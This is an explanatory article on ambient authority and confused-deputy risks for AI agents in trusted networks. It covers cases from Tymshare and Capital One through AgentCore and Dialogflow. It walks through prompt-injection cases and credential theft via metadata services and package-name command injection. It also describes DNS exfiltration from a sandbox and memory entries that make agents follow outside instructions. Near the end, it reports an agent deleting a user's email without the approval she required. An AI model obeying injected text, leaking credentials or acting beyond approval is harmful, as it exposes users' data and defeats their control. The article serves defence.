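# Ambient authority and confused deputy risks when AI agents run inside trusted networks

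## What are ambient authority and the confused deputy?

In most computer systems, when a program tries to read a file, change a record or send a message, it names the resource and the system checks whether the program, or the account it runs under, has permission. Security researchers call this kind of permission ambient authority. It applies to whatever the program names, and the program doesn't have to state which of its permissions it is using or for whom. A well-known weakness is that someone who lacks a permission can sometimes get a program that has it to use it for them. A program used this way is called a confused deputy. Both ideas are older than language models, but they matter again because companies now give these models accounts, network positions and tools, and then have them read email, documents and web pages that outsiders wrote.

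### The compiler and the billing file

The name comes from Norm Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls his account "a nearly true story", with only inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Customers ran it on their own code and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.

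The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A customer who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system checked, found the compiler's license and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

It is hard to say which part of the system was broken, because each obvious repair Hardy considers has a problem. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and some people might be entitled to put files there. It could refuse only the billing file, but then somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file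 arrived. In Hardy's account, the output code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when staff granted the license. To foresee this, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

The problem was that the compiler could not specify which permissions to use when it opened a file. It had two sets, the customer's and its own license, but could pass only a file name to the operating system. The operating system therefore let the compiler use its license to open a file that the customer had named.

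Tymshare's first fix was a new system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. A request for the billing file on the customer's authority would then have failed, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system also had permissions that didn't involve files. The rules for opening a file had also grown more complex, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they took fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the permission to use it.

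*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes through distributed systems, reduces the case to four conditions. Take a user U, a deputy D, and a privilege (o, r), meaning the right r over the object o:

1. U does not have (o, r).
2. D does have (o, r).
3. U sends D a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, D exercises (o, r).

The write to the billing file meets all four conditions. The write to the statistics file does too, because the customer had no right to write there, the compiler did, and running the compiler caused the write. Nobody would call that a fault, since allowing that write was the whole purpose of the license. Taken literally, the four conditions cover every program that does something for its users that they may not do directly, which is much of what servers are for.

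*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines a deputy as a program that must manage authorities from more than one source. A deputy becomes confused when someone manipulates it into using its authority inappropriately. Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue that the compiler was entitled to its access but used it for the wrong purpose, because one party gave the authorization and another chose the resource. Tymshare had authorized access to both files but had chosen only the statistics file, while the customer chose the billing file.

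### When naming a thing is enough

Miller and colleagues define ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". In practice, authority is ambient if a program can access a resource just by naming it. On Unix, which Tymshare's operating system resembled, a program opens a file by calling a function with the file's name and the kind of access requested. The program presents no credential, and the system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under.

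Their analogy is a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone entitled to pass. This is convenient, but a person who is both an employee and an errand-runner for a customer cannot choose to try a door only as the errand-runner. If the employee may enter, the door opens, and no one can tell from this which role opened it.

Ambient authority causes little trouble when the same person supplies both the names and the permissions, as when someone opens their own letter in their own word processor. The confused deputy problem arises only when a second party can influence which names the program uses without having the permissions that will apply to those names.

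### The older vocabulary, and how far it helps

Most of the standard terms for this subject are in the glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. A principal is a person, program or organisation to which a system grants permissions and which it can therefore hold accountable. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that principal may take the requested action. An access control list, or access list, belongs to a particular resource and names the principals that may use it.

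The same tutorial sets out eight design principles for protection, two of which recur throughout the literature on agents. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with only the permissions the job requires. Complete mediation means that a system should check every access to every object.

Tymshare's system met these standards better than one might expect. The operating system did check the request for the billing file, and it correctly identified the compiler as the requester. An access list on the billing file that included the compiler would also have allowed the request, and Hardy leaves it as an exercise for the reader to show that access lists do not solve the problem. Complete mediation depends on knowing the source of each request, but here "the source" could mean either the compiler, which sent the request, or the customer, who decided what was in it.

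Least privilege would have helped more, since a license limited to the statistics file would have protected the billing records. But a customer could still have named the statistics file, and the compiler would have overwritten it, so Hardy reminds anyone proposing a solution that this file needs protection too. In the simplified version that Miller and colleagues tell, the compiler writes billing records as part of its job, so it has no unnecessary permission to remove. Narrower permissions limit the damage a confused deputy can do, but it can still be made to misuse the permissions it keeps.

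### The same fault in a web browser

Many more people have encountered the problem as cross-site request forgery. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the session. The browser attaches that cookie to every later request to the site, so the site can recognise the user from one page to the next.

*Cross-Site Request Forgeries* (Zeller and Felten, 2008) explains the attack with a user, Alice, who visits a malicious site while logged in to another site. An element of the malicious page, such as an image link, causes her browser to send a request to the site she is logged in to. The browser adds her cookie because the request is going to that site. The site finds a valid cookie, treats the request as Alice's and carries it out. The attacker never learns what the cookie contains and doesn't need to. According to Zeller and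 Felten, the attack works because websites "authenticate the web browser, not the user".

Zeller and Felten looked at about ten popular sites and reported serious flaws in four. At the bank ING Direct, a malicious page could open an account in a customer's name and move the customer's money to the attacker. The bank did not check which site had triggered a request, so the attacker's request was carried out with the customer's permissions. Encrypting the connection did not prevent this, because the request came from the customer's browser. Zeller and Felten believed that all four sites had fixed the flaws by the time of the paper's October 2008 revision.

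*Defeating Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks with Browser-Enforced Authenticity Protection* classifies the attack as a confused deputy problem, with the browser as the user's deputy. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's standards body, gives much the same diagnosis in *Cookies* (2026), its current draft of the cookie standard. The draft has a section headed "Ambient Authority", as did the standard it would replace, Barth's *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (2011). The problem it describes has the same structure as Hardy's billing file example. According to the draft, cookies encourage developers to separate designation (the web address) from authorization (the cookie), so a browser may supply the user's authorization for an address chosen by an attacker.

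The usual defences supply the missing information about where a request began. A site can mark its cookies so that browsers leave them out of requests that other sites start. It can also put an unpredictable value in its own forms and reject any submission that lacks it. Zeller and Felten note that a site could in principle end the danger by demanding a password for every request, but this would make the site almost unusable.

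### Agents, tool calls and MCP

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that plans steps and carries them out by calling tools, which are functions that can, for example, search a database, edit a file, operate a browser or send a message. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The software around the model gives it a description of each tool. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in concrete values, such as a customer number. The software executes the call and returns the result to the model as more text, which can affect what the model does next. Only the software accesses the database, and it does so with whatever credentials it holds.

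Developers once had to write a separate connection for each data source. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, from the AI company Anthropic, presented an open standard that replaces these with a common format. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server offers data or tools, and an MCP client, which is the AI application, connects to it. The project released a new version of the specification on July 28, 2026, and Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits. Under that version, a tool call includes the tool's name and input values, the protocol version, the identity of the client software and a list of features the client supports. A server can also require an access token, but neither the token nor the call records whose words led the model to make the call.

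That omission matters because an agent may be acting on text from several people at once. The simplest case involves only its own user. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who asks a company's agent to show everyone's salary. The employee isn't allowed to read the personnel database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work there. If the agent runs the query, it uses its own authority on the employee's behalf, as the compiler did for Tymshare's customer. The requester can also be another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the pattern is not specific to AI, but describes language models as particularly susceptible because their training does not generally teach them to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

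The words may also come from someone who is not a user. Prompt injection is text that a model reads and follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it.

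The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant that shows both routes. Its tool took a patient number and returned that patient's record, and it could read every record in the database. A logged-in patient who asked for another patient's record by number received it. Quarkslab then added a line to the model's standing instructions restricting it to the logged-in patient, and the same request failed. But when the patient submitted a web page containing a hidden request for the other record, the assistant returned it again. Quarkslab stopped this by changing the tool to check that the number in the call belonged to the logged-in patient. The application was home-made and ran a small model from March 2024, so the test doesn't show how often current models follow such hidden requests. The flaw in the original tool would remain even with a better model, though, because the tool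 would return the record for any number it received.

An agent that has its own permissions and reads other people's text is therefore in the same position as the compiler, and in one respect a worse one. The compiler took a single file name from the customer, in a field meant for file names, and could only write output to that file. An agent can pick up names anywhere in the text it reads, and that text can also influence which operation it performs on them.

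Quarkslab and David C disagree somewhat about how to respond. Quarkslab concludes that the confused deputy is an authorization issue, not an AI issue, and should be fixed with permission checks in the tools. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so developers can only reduce the risk and limit the harm, whereas they can repair a classical confused deputy. Both still want safeguards outside the model that constrain what it can do. But Quarkslab's check works only because the logged-in patient had no right to the other record. For example, an assistant might read an employee's email and be able to send messages from the same account, and an outsider's email might get it to forward a confidential file. The employee is entitled to read the file and send mail, so checking the tool call against the employee's permissions finds nothing wrong, even though an outsider chose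 the action, as with Alice's browser.

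## What can an agent reach because of where it runs?

Many systems inside a company use location-based authorization, which means they decide whether to allow a request based on the network or machine it comes from. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares this to an airport. Passengers go through one security checkpoint, and after that everyone near the boarding gates counts as trusted and the checkpoint has no further control over them.

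An agent running on an internal server is already inside the network perimeter, so it can connect to whatever the server can, whether or not its task requires it. Conventional software on the same server has the same access but uses little of it. A payroll program could open the engineering team's dashboard, but it won't, because nobody wrote code for that. An agent chooses which addresses to connect to as it works, partly based on text it has read, so access that was harmless while unused can become a risk.

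### Services that check only the sender's position

The simplest case is an internal service with no login, such as a staff wiki, a monitoring dashboard or a tool for releasing software. Only a firewall at the edge of the network keeps outsiders from connecting, and the service's owners assume that everyone on the network is an employee or a program working for one. An agent on that network with a tool for fetching web pages can usually open these services as easily as public websites, unless someone has restricted which addresses the tool accepts.

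Databases often check the sender's network address. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator can apply a setting called "trust" to a range of addresses. Anyone connecting from that range can log in without a password, as any database user the rule covers. The administrator is assuming that every program in the range deserves the same access, including programs that colleagues install later. Many databases also require a password, which makes the address check only a first filter.

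Some programs accept connections only from the machine they run on. Developers use this for test databases, administration pages and small helper programs, and often leave out the password because other machines can't connect. The operating system enforces this restriction well, but leaving out the password is safe only if all software on the machine does what the developer wants. A coding agent on the developer's laptop can also connect to these programs, and it may follow instructions in a bug report written by a stranger.

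A server for shared disks typically checks which machine sent a request. The Network File System, a long-standing way to share files between Unix machines, traditionally also trusts that machine to identify the user who wants the file. This works as long as the machine's administrator controls everything on it. Operators also attach shared folders to the isolated environments in which agents run, so that an agent can work on the files. The agent can then reach everything else in the folder, including any configuration files in which other programs keep passwords. If the agent can write to the folder, it can also change files that other programs will later read or run.

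### How the metadata service turns a position into a credential

Programs on rented cloud machines often need credentials to call other cloud services, for example to read stored files. Developers used to put long-lived keys into their code or copy them onto machines by hand. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered a replacement called the metadata service, an address that only software on the machine can reach. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that the service supplies temporary, frequently changed credentials for whatever role the customer has attached to the machine. A role is an account for software, with its own list of permissions.

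In the original version of the service, a program could get the credentials with one ordinary web request. The service checked only that the request came from the machine, and its designers assumed that the program sending it wanted the credentials for its own work.

This makes the metadata service more dangerous to expose than a wiki without a password. An intruder who loses their connection to the internal network also loses access to the wiki, but copied credentials can work from elsewhere until they expire. The storage service that later receives them may check identity properly and still allow the request, because the credentials are valid for a known role and nothing shows that the sender got them by passing a location check.

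### Capital One, 2019

The best-known case is the theft of data from the American bank Capital One. The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025) describes how Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, scanned millions of public addresses associated with AWS for vulnerable systems. Capital One had a web application firewall, a program that filters a website's incoming traffic. According to Krebs on Security (2019), a misconfiguration let the intruder trick this firewall into relaying requests to the metadata service. The service returned credentials for the firewall's role, which had permission to list and read the files in any of the bank's storage areas.

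This made the firewall a confused deputy for Thompson. Nothing checked whether the request had started on the machine or only passed through it. The firewall's excessive permissions were a separate mistake, since a firewall has no obvious reason to read credit card applications.

Thompson took the data on March 22 and 23, 2019. An outside researcher reported the weakness to Capital One in July, and the bank then fixed the configuration. By the bank's count, the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The data included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 linked bank account numbers and 1 million Canadian Social Insurance numbers. Almost two years later, the bank found another 4,700 customers and applicants whose Social Security numbers were in the stolen files. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of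 wire fraud and computer intrusions* reports that the bank was fined $80 million and settled with customers for $190 million.

The Ninth Circuit found that Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations, including Capital One, and data from at least 30. She also used stolen credentials to start new servers in customers' accounts and mine cryptocurrency at their expense. She could download data only where the credentials permitted it, which probably explains some of the gap between 200 and 30, although the opinion doesn't break the numbers down.

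### What the second version added

AWS released a second version of the metadata service later in 2019. The first weakness discussed in the announcement is a misconfigured web application firewall, though AWS does not mention Capital One. The main change is that software must first request a secret token, then include it in every later request. A token lasts at most six hours and works directly only from the machine that requested it.

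The protection comes mostly from how software has to ask for the token:

- The request must use a method that websites rarely need. AWS studied misconfigured firewalls and found that the vast majority would not pass such a request on.
- The service refuses to issue a token if the request carries a standard label that many relaying programs add to record the original sender.
- By default, the network packet containing the token can travel only one step. If the machine is wrongly set up to forward traffic for others, the packet expires before it leaves.

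AWS also examined server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider make a web application send requests for them. It concluded that the new procedure would stop the vast majority of those flaws from exposing the metadata service. However, AWS maintained that the original version was "fully secure" and left both enabled by default, so customers did not have to switch. The company did not announce until 2023 that new types of machine would support only the second version unless a customer turned the first back on (InfoQ, 2023).

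All three measures help distinguish requests that began on the machine from those that software on the machine relayed, a distinction that was missing at Capital One. They do not establish which program on the machine made the request or whose instructions it was following. An agent that can run code can request the token without a relay because its code is already on the machine.

### The AgentCore findings

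Amazon's platform for agents, Bedrock AgentCore, runs agents and their tools inside small virtual machines. Each machine has a metadata service that requires tokens, as version 2 of Amazon's instance metadata service does. *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, from the security company BeyondTrust, found that any code inside such a machine could still obtain the credentials of the attached role. One cloud permission also let its holder run commands directly inside the machine, bypassing the model and any safeguards around it.

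An outsider would first need a way to run code in the agent's sandbox, and BeyondTrust published one on September 28, 2026. AgentCore includes a Code Interpreter, a sandbox in which agents run code. AWS supplies a Python development kit for it, with a function that installs software packages in the sandbox. The function inserted the package name into a command and submitted it to be run. Mascellino (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, describes how a specially written package name could add a second command. In BeyondTrust's test, that command read the temporary credentials of the sandbox's role.

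The function checked package names, but only against an incomplete list of forbidden characters. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) lists version 1.6.1 of the kit as the fix for this flaw. That version tested names against a pattern instead, but BeyondTrust researcher Sergio Garcia found a name that fitted the pattern and still ran a command. AWS fixed this bypass in version 1.18.1, according to its *CVE-2026-16796* (2026). Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took*, dates the two fixes to April and July. The July fix also puts each name in quotation marks, so the system treats it as text rather than as part of a command. AWS rated both flaws 7.3 out of 10 on version 3.1 of the standard severity scale and 8.4 on version 4.0.

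Credentials could leak only if someone influenced the package name, the kit was an affected version, and the customer had attached a role to the sandbox. Influencing the name may not be hard. Mascellino writes that it can come from a user's request, untrusted content the agent processes, or the list of required packages in an untrusted code repository. AWS advised customers who could not upgrade not to pass any "untrusted or model-generated input" to the function. This advice is sensible, but it rules out letting the agent decide which packages it needs.

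The virtual machine worked as designed, and BeyondTrust did not break out of it. But the credentials were available inside, and they could be used for anything the role was allowed to do elsewhere in the customer's cloud account. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter's 'Sandbox' mode allows DNS queries* (2026) found that the default role in Amazon's starter toolkit for AgentCore could read every storage area and stored secret in the account, and had full access to one of Amazon's database services. This is much the same mistake as with Capital One's firewall. A Code Interpreter also works without a role, and then the metadata service has no credentials to expose, so BeyondTrust recommends leaving the role off wherever the code does not need to call AWS.

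### Zero trust

Well before companies had AI agents, security engineers had begun to argue that location should not count as proof of anything. Google acted on this idea early and publicly. *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) explains that an attacker who gets through a company's perimeter has fairly easy access to everything on the privileged network inside. Google therefore set out to do without a privileged network and moved its internal applications onto the internet. According to a later USENIX abstract, access under the new system depends on the user, the device and the device's condition, regardless of the user's location or network.

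This approach is called zero trust, and Rose and colleagues set out its principles for US federal agencies. A request from inside the company's network must meet the same requirements as one from outside. Location may still be a factor, but it is never sufficient by itself. The system grants only the permissions the task needs, and it decides on access separately for each resource and session, so being logged in to one system does not give access to another. In the airport analogy, zero trust moves the checkpoint from the terminal entrance to each gate, which makes the area where people count as trusted as small as possible.

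Zero trust removes most of the access an agent gets just by running on an internal server. The wiki and the database would reject its requests unless someone had given it an account. Coverage is unlikely to be complete, however, as Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and older perimeter defences while they modernise. Programs that listen only on their own machine are also easy to overlook, since their traffic never crosses a network where a company could put a checkpoint.

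The same rule is harder to apply to the metadata service, which can't simply demand a credential because it exists to give a program its first one. At least once, the service has to accept where the program runs in place of an identity. A company using AWS can limit the consequences by blocking access to the service with local firewall rules, attaching a narrower role, or switching the service off.

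### Limits on outgoing connections

Another defence restricts where an agent can send data. An outsider whose text gets an agent to collect confidential data still needs a way to receive it, which a sandbox that can't connect to the internet should not provide.

AgentCore's Code Interpreter has a setting of this kind, called Sandbox mode, which AWS originally advertised as complete isolation. BeyondTrust found that it still allowed name lookups, the queries that find the numerical address behind a web address. The owner of a web domain can run the server that answers lookups for it, so code in the sandbox could send data to an outsider in the names it looked up and receive instructions in the answers. BeyondTrust reported this in September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November, withdrew it, and in December decided to change the documentation instead. It closed the gap in April 2026, a month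 after BeyondTrust published the finding.

Even a complete block has to leave open the routes the agent needs for its work. An assistant that sends email or posts to a shared repository can move data out that way, and no firewall rule will stop it, because the company wants it to use that route. AgentCore also shows how the two kinds of protection can conflict. In the statement that BeyondTrust reproduces, AWS recommends a third setting to customers who want full control over network traffic. This setting places the Code Interpreter inside the customer's own private network, where it can reach "databases, internal APIs, and services in private subnets". The company gains control over outgoing connections, but the agent is now on the same network as every database that admits requests by address. The setting is a clear improvement only if those databases also require credentials.

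### What a valid account still opens

Stronger identity checks and tighter network rules help least when the agent is supposed to have the access. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with the credentials and work computer of a human resources employee may still get into the employee database, because that account is allowed to use it. They also describe what amounts to a confused deputy risk in software agents that help manage security, and add that these agents may face weaker login requirements than people, such as a single key where a person would need a second proof of identity.

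An attacker who gets an agent to follow their text doesn't have to steal credentials, because the agent logs in with its own account from the machine where it normally runs. Rose and colleagues hope that monitoring will catch a compromised account when its behaviour departs from its usual pattern. That may work for an agent with one narrow job, but an agent that does varied work has a less regular pattern. In the AgentCore case, Mascellino reports that BeyondTrust warned an attacker's actions could look like normal application activity in Amazon's logs. Giving each agent its own identity would show more clearly which one acted, but it wouldn't block a permitted query or stop the email assistant from forwarding a confidential file.

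## What can an agent do with a service account or a person's login?

An agent usually works with existing or broadly set permissions rather than an account created for its task. A developer may give it a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person, and all of the agent's users then work through that account. A user may grant it a token for their own mail or files. Or it may run on a computer where someone is already logged in and use whatever that person can use.

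### Where an agent's permissions come from

When an agent uses a shared service account, the database's access rules and logs refer to that account, whichever customer or employee started the conversation. Any check on whether that person may have a particular invoice therefore has to happen earlier, in the software that admits people to the agent or in the tool that fetches the invoice. In the documentation for its AgentCore harness, a ready-made program for running a model as an agent, AWS warns that any principal that passes the login "reaches the tools and capabilities configured on the harness", and that the customer is responsible for checking callers and their input. A customer who wants tool calls to run with each user's own permissions has to configure that separately.

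Developers like shared accounts because there is only one credential to store and users don't have to approve anything. But the account needs the permissions required for every user's work. If one agent answers payroll questions for the finance team and server questions for engineers, its account needs access to both kinds of data, and an engineer can get payroll data through the agent unless another check prevents it.

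Agents can also end up sharing credentials unintentionally. AWS lets customers run several agents on one instance, a virtual machine in the customer's own cloud account. On August 10, 2026, AWS stated in its documentation that AgentCore "doesn't isolate credentials between agents on the same instance", so any code there could read every agent's credentials. Under that description, an agent with a carefully limited role effectively had the permissions of every agent on the instance. By August 30, AWS had narrowed the wording to say only that code on the instance can read "the credentials available to it", which leaves unclear whether the isolation had improved.

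A user's token avoids part of this problem, because one employee's token doesn't open another employee's mailbox. The agent's software sends the user to the mail provider, which lists the requested permissions. If the user approves, the provider issues a token limited to those permissions, called its scope. The agent can use the token even when the user is away, until it expires or the user revokes it. The scope usually describes a kind of action, such as reading mail, rather than a task, so someone who wants help finding one flight confirmation typically has to let the agent read the whole mailbox. Users also approve the scope once, before they know what they will later ask for or what the agent will read along the way.

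On a person's own computer, there may be no approval step. A coding agent normally runs under the developer's user account, so the operating system lets it open any file the developer can open. These files may include keys for other servers, configuration files with passwords, and the saved logins of command-line tools. An agent that controls the developer's browser can also use the websites where the developer is logged in. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes an engineer who was doing design work with an agent on a work laptop. When the agent needed details of the company's AWS environment, it used the engineer's existing login in AWS's command-line tool. The anecdote comes from a customer of HYPR, which sells a product for this problem, but the set-up is ordinary. Because the agent's requests carry the engineer's credentials, AWS's logs would attribute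 them to the engineer.

A person's login often gives the broadest access of the three, since people collect permissions over years of different jobs and projects. A service account can at least start with narrow access.

### Subtracting what the task needs

These cases are easier to compare by the agent's exposure, meaning the actions that its credentials permit but its task doesn't need. If an agent only has to look up delivery dates but its account can also issue refunds, then issuing refunds is part of its exposure. Someone who steers the agent can try any action its credentials permit, but the company can remove the unneeded permissions without affecting the task.

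Let U be the set of actions the requester is permitted to take without the agent. Then P − U is the set of actions they can take only through the agent, such as writing to the billing file at Tymshare. If the agent uses a shared service account, P − U can be large for an ordinary user. If it uses a person's own token or login, P − U is empty as long as that person makes the request, even though P − T may be very large. If a stranger's text steers the agent, U is the set of actions the stranger is permitted to take. That set is probably empty, so P − U is probably all of P.

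Both subtractions depend on an accurate P, and the list of permissions attached to an account can understate it because some permissions lead to others. An account that can read stored passwords can in effect do whatever those passwords allow, and an account that can call a second agent may be able to use that agent's permissions indirectly. P therefore has to include everything the agent could reach through such steps.

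T is harder to write down, because an agent's needs depend on what users ask and which steps the model chooses. Administrators also have a reason to overestimate it, since an agent with too few permissions fails and someone complains, while an unnecessary permission causes no visible trouble until somebody misuses it. The number of actions in P − T is a poor measure of risk, because permission to delete a company's backups may matter more than permission to read a thousand public documents. P − T is best used to find permissions to remove.

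### AgentCorruption

Zenity Labs, the research group of the security company Zenity, published an unusually clear example on October 8, 2026. The attack, which it named AgentCorruption, again targeted Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. Zenity Labs found that anyone able to chat with one public agent could take over the other AgentCore agents in the same AWS account and region.

In *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), researchers built a simple agent with a standard tool for making web requests. In the chat, they asked it to get its role's temporary credentials from the metadata service and send them to a server they controlled, and it did. A tool for running commands worked just as well. The credentials were also valid outside Amazon's platform, so the researchers could continue from their own computer without the agent.

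The attacker here was the agent's own user, and the attack didn't require hidden text in a document or web page. The permissions belonged to the agent's role, but the request came from whoever opened the chat, and nothing outside the model checked whether that person should be able to get the role's credentials.

How much harm followed depended on what the role permitted. The first column below is based on Cornelißen's list of the default role's permissions. The second gives what the public agent would plausibly need if it handled customer support and remembered each customer's earlier messages.

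| The default role permitted (P) | The support agent needs (T) | Exposure (P − T) |
|---|---|---|
| Listing log groups, which gave the identifiers of all agents and memory stores in the region | Writing to its own log | A directory of every other agent |
| Downloading the program images of all agents | Its own image | Other agents' source code and anything packed with it |
| Calling any agent | Nothing, if it works alone | Use of internal agents that were never meant to be public |
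| Reading stored conversations of all users | The current customer's conversation | Everyone else's conversations |
| Adding and deleting entries in any agent's memory | Adding to the current conversation | Tampering with what other agents remember |
| Retrieving keys and secrets for connected services | Keys for its own tools, if it has any | Keys for other agents' tools |

In most of these rows, the support agent needs the type of action, but only on its own resources. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* makes the same point about the role that Amazon's starter toolkit for AgentCore created automatically. The role's policy had a wildcard, which matches everything, where it should have had the name of the agent's own resource. The role also let the agent run code in any code interpreter in the account, and so use the permissions of the interpreter's role. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security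 research team, had already criticised the toolkit's role because it gave agents access to each other's memory. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'* dates that finding to April 2026.

The keys in the last row extend P beyond Amazon. For example, an agent that can retrieve another agent's key for a sales database can reach that database even though no AWS policy lists it. The stolen credentials expire within hours, but changes to memory last longer. The researchers wrote entries into other agents' long-term memory that made those agents follow instructions from an outside address before each answer. Employees would have kept using these agents with no obvious sign that anything had changed.

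### The fixes, and whether it was a vulnerability

According to Zenity's timeline, as Cornelißen gives it, the researchers reported the metadata access to AWS on December 25, 2025, and the breadth of the default role on January 12, 2026. On February 14, AWS began starting all newly deployed agents with only the second version of the metadata service. It told Zenity on February 25 that it was working on the cause, but closed the first report as "informative" on April 12. The default role had not changed when Zenity checked on June 22, more than five months after reporting it. When Zenity checked again on September 29, AWS had changed the role so that it could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or retrieve secrets from Secrets Manager, Amazon's store for passwords and keys.

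The February change made the first step harder, especially for an agent that can send only simple web requests. It does less to stop an agent that can run code, and AWS still warns that "any code or actor" inside the virtual machine can get the role's credentials. Narrowing the role improved safety more, because it limits what anyone can do with those credentials, however they get them. A company that deployed agents before these changes should check which role each agent runs under and what that role now permits.

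AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability. Cornelißen reports that a spokesperson told two news outlets that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". Eswar's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company also stressed that access to a different customer account requires explicit authorization. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) found no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research, and no entry for it in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

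The company has a point, because each step used a permission that the role had, the boundary between customers' accounts held, and AWS did warn about the credentials in its documentation. AWS also states that the policies its AgentCore command-line tool creates are for development and testing, "not suitable for production environments". But the broad role was the default, and such warnings help only customers who read them and then write their own policy. AWS later narrowed the role, which suggests that the old default was hard to defend, whatever the problem should be called.

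Eswar also summarises AWS's general advice, which closely matches the two subtractions. Least privilege means making P − T small. AWS adds that an agent's role should have no greater privileges than the users who invoke it, which would make P − U empty. An internal agent can meet this rule if its users all have the same job. A public chatbot can't meet it literally, because its users have no permissions in the company's account and the agent needs at least a few to run. With a mixed group of employees, the role would have to shrink to the permissions they all share, which might be too narrow for any of their work. In the last two cases, the tools themselves need to check who is asking for what.

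### Rogue Agent

A review of the default role's policy would have revealed most of the exposure in AgentCorruption. The case that the security company Varonis published in July 2026 would have been harder to find that way, because the permission involved looked narrow.

Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes a flaw in Dialogflow CX, a Google service with which companies build chatbots for customers. The flaw was in Code Blocks, a feature that lets developers add their own Python code to a chatbot. Someone with permission to edit one agent could insert code that stayed in place and affected other agents. PointGuard AI's *One Permission Turns Google Dialogflow CX Into a Rogue Agent* explains that, by default, the agents in a Google Cloud project, which is a container for a customer's related resources, shared one environment for running code, so anyone allowed to edit one agent could also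 run code alongside the others.

The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* (2026) reports that an attacker could have read live conversations, stolen what customers had typed, and made the chatbots send messages of the attacker's choosing, such as a request to re-enter a password. The flaw affected only organisations that used Code Blocks together with Playbooks, another Dialogflow feature, and it reached only agents with Code Blocks. An outsider would first have needed an account with edit rights.

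Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) reported the fix, and PointGuard AI adds that Google knew of no customer whose agents had been compromised. The missing protection was separation between agents. The attack did not depend on a model error, so a model better at recognising suspicious requests would not have helped.

For someone allowed to edit one agent, P on paper was a single permission. In practice it included control over other agents in the project, which the customer could not have learned from the list of permissions. A company could have followed least privilege carefully, giving each developer access to one chatbot, and still been exposed. AgentCorruption required much less of an attacker, who needed only a chat window, but customers could protect themselves by writing a narrower role, whereas the remedy for Rogue Agent depended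 mainly on Google.

An earlier flaw in Dialogflow CX was more like the case of Hardy's compiler. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, concerns webhooks, the outside addresses a chatbot contacts during a conversation. A developer who could edit an agent's webhooks could set them to authenticate with the access token of Dialogflow's own service account. Because the developer chose where the webhooks connected but they used the service account's permissions, the developer's access grew from one agent to the whole project. Google fixed the flaw on its own servers in February 2025, and customers did not need to act.

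### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also use its excess permissions while trying to do what its user wants. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes the case of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. On February 23, 2026, she connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her real email account. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved.

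The same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was much larger, and the software appears to have lost the instruction to wait when it compressed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent started deleting messages. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

Nothing outside the model enforced the wait. The task needed only read permission at that stage, but the account also allowed deletion. Read-only access would have prevented the loss, although Yue presumably wanted the agent to delete messages once she had agreed. Her approval would have added deletion to T, but P included it from the start.

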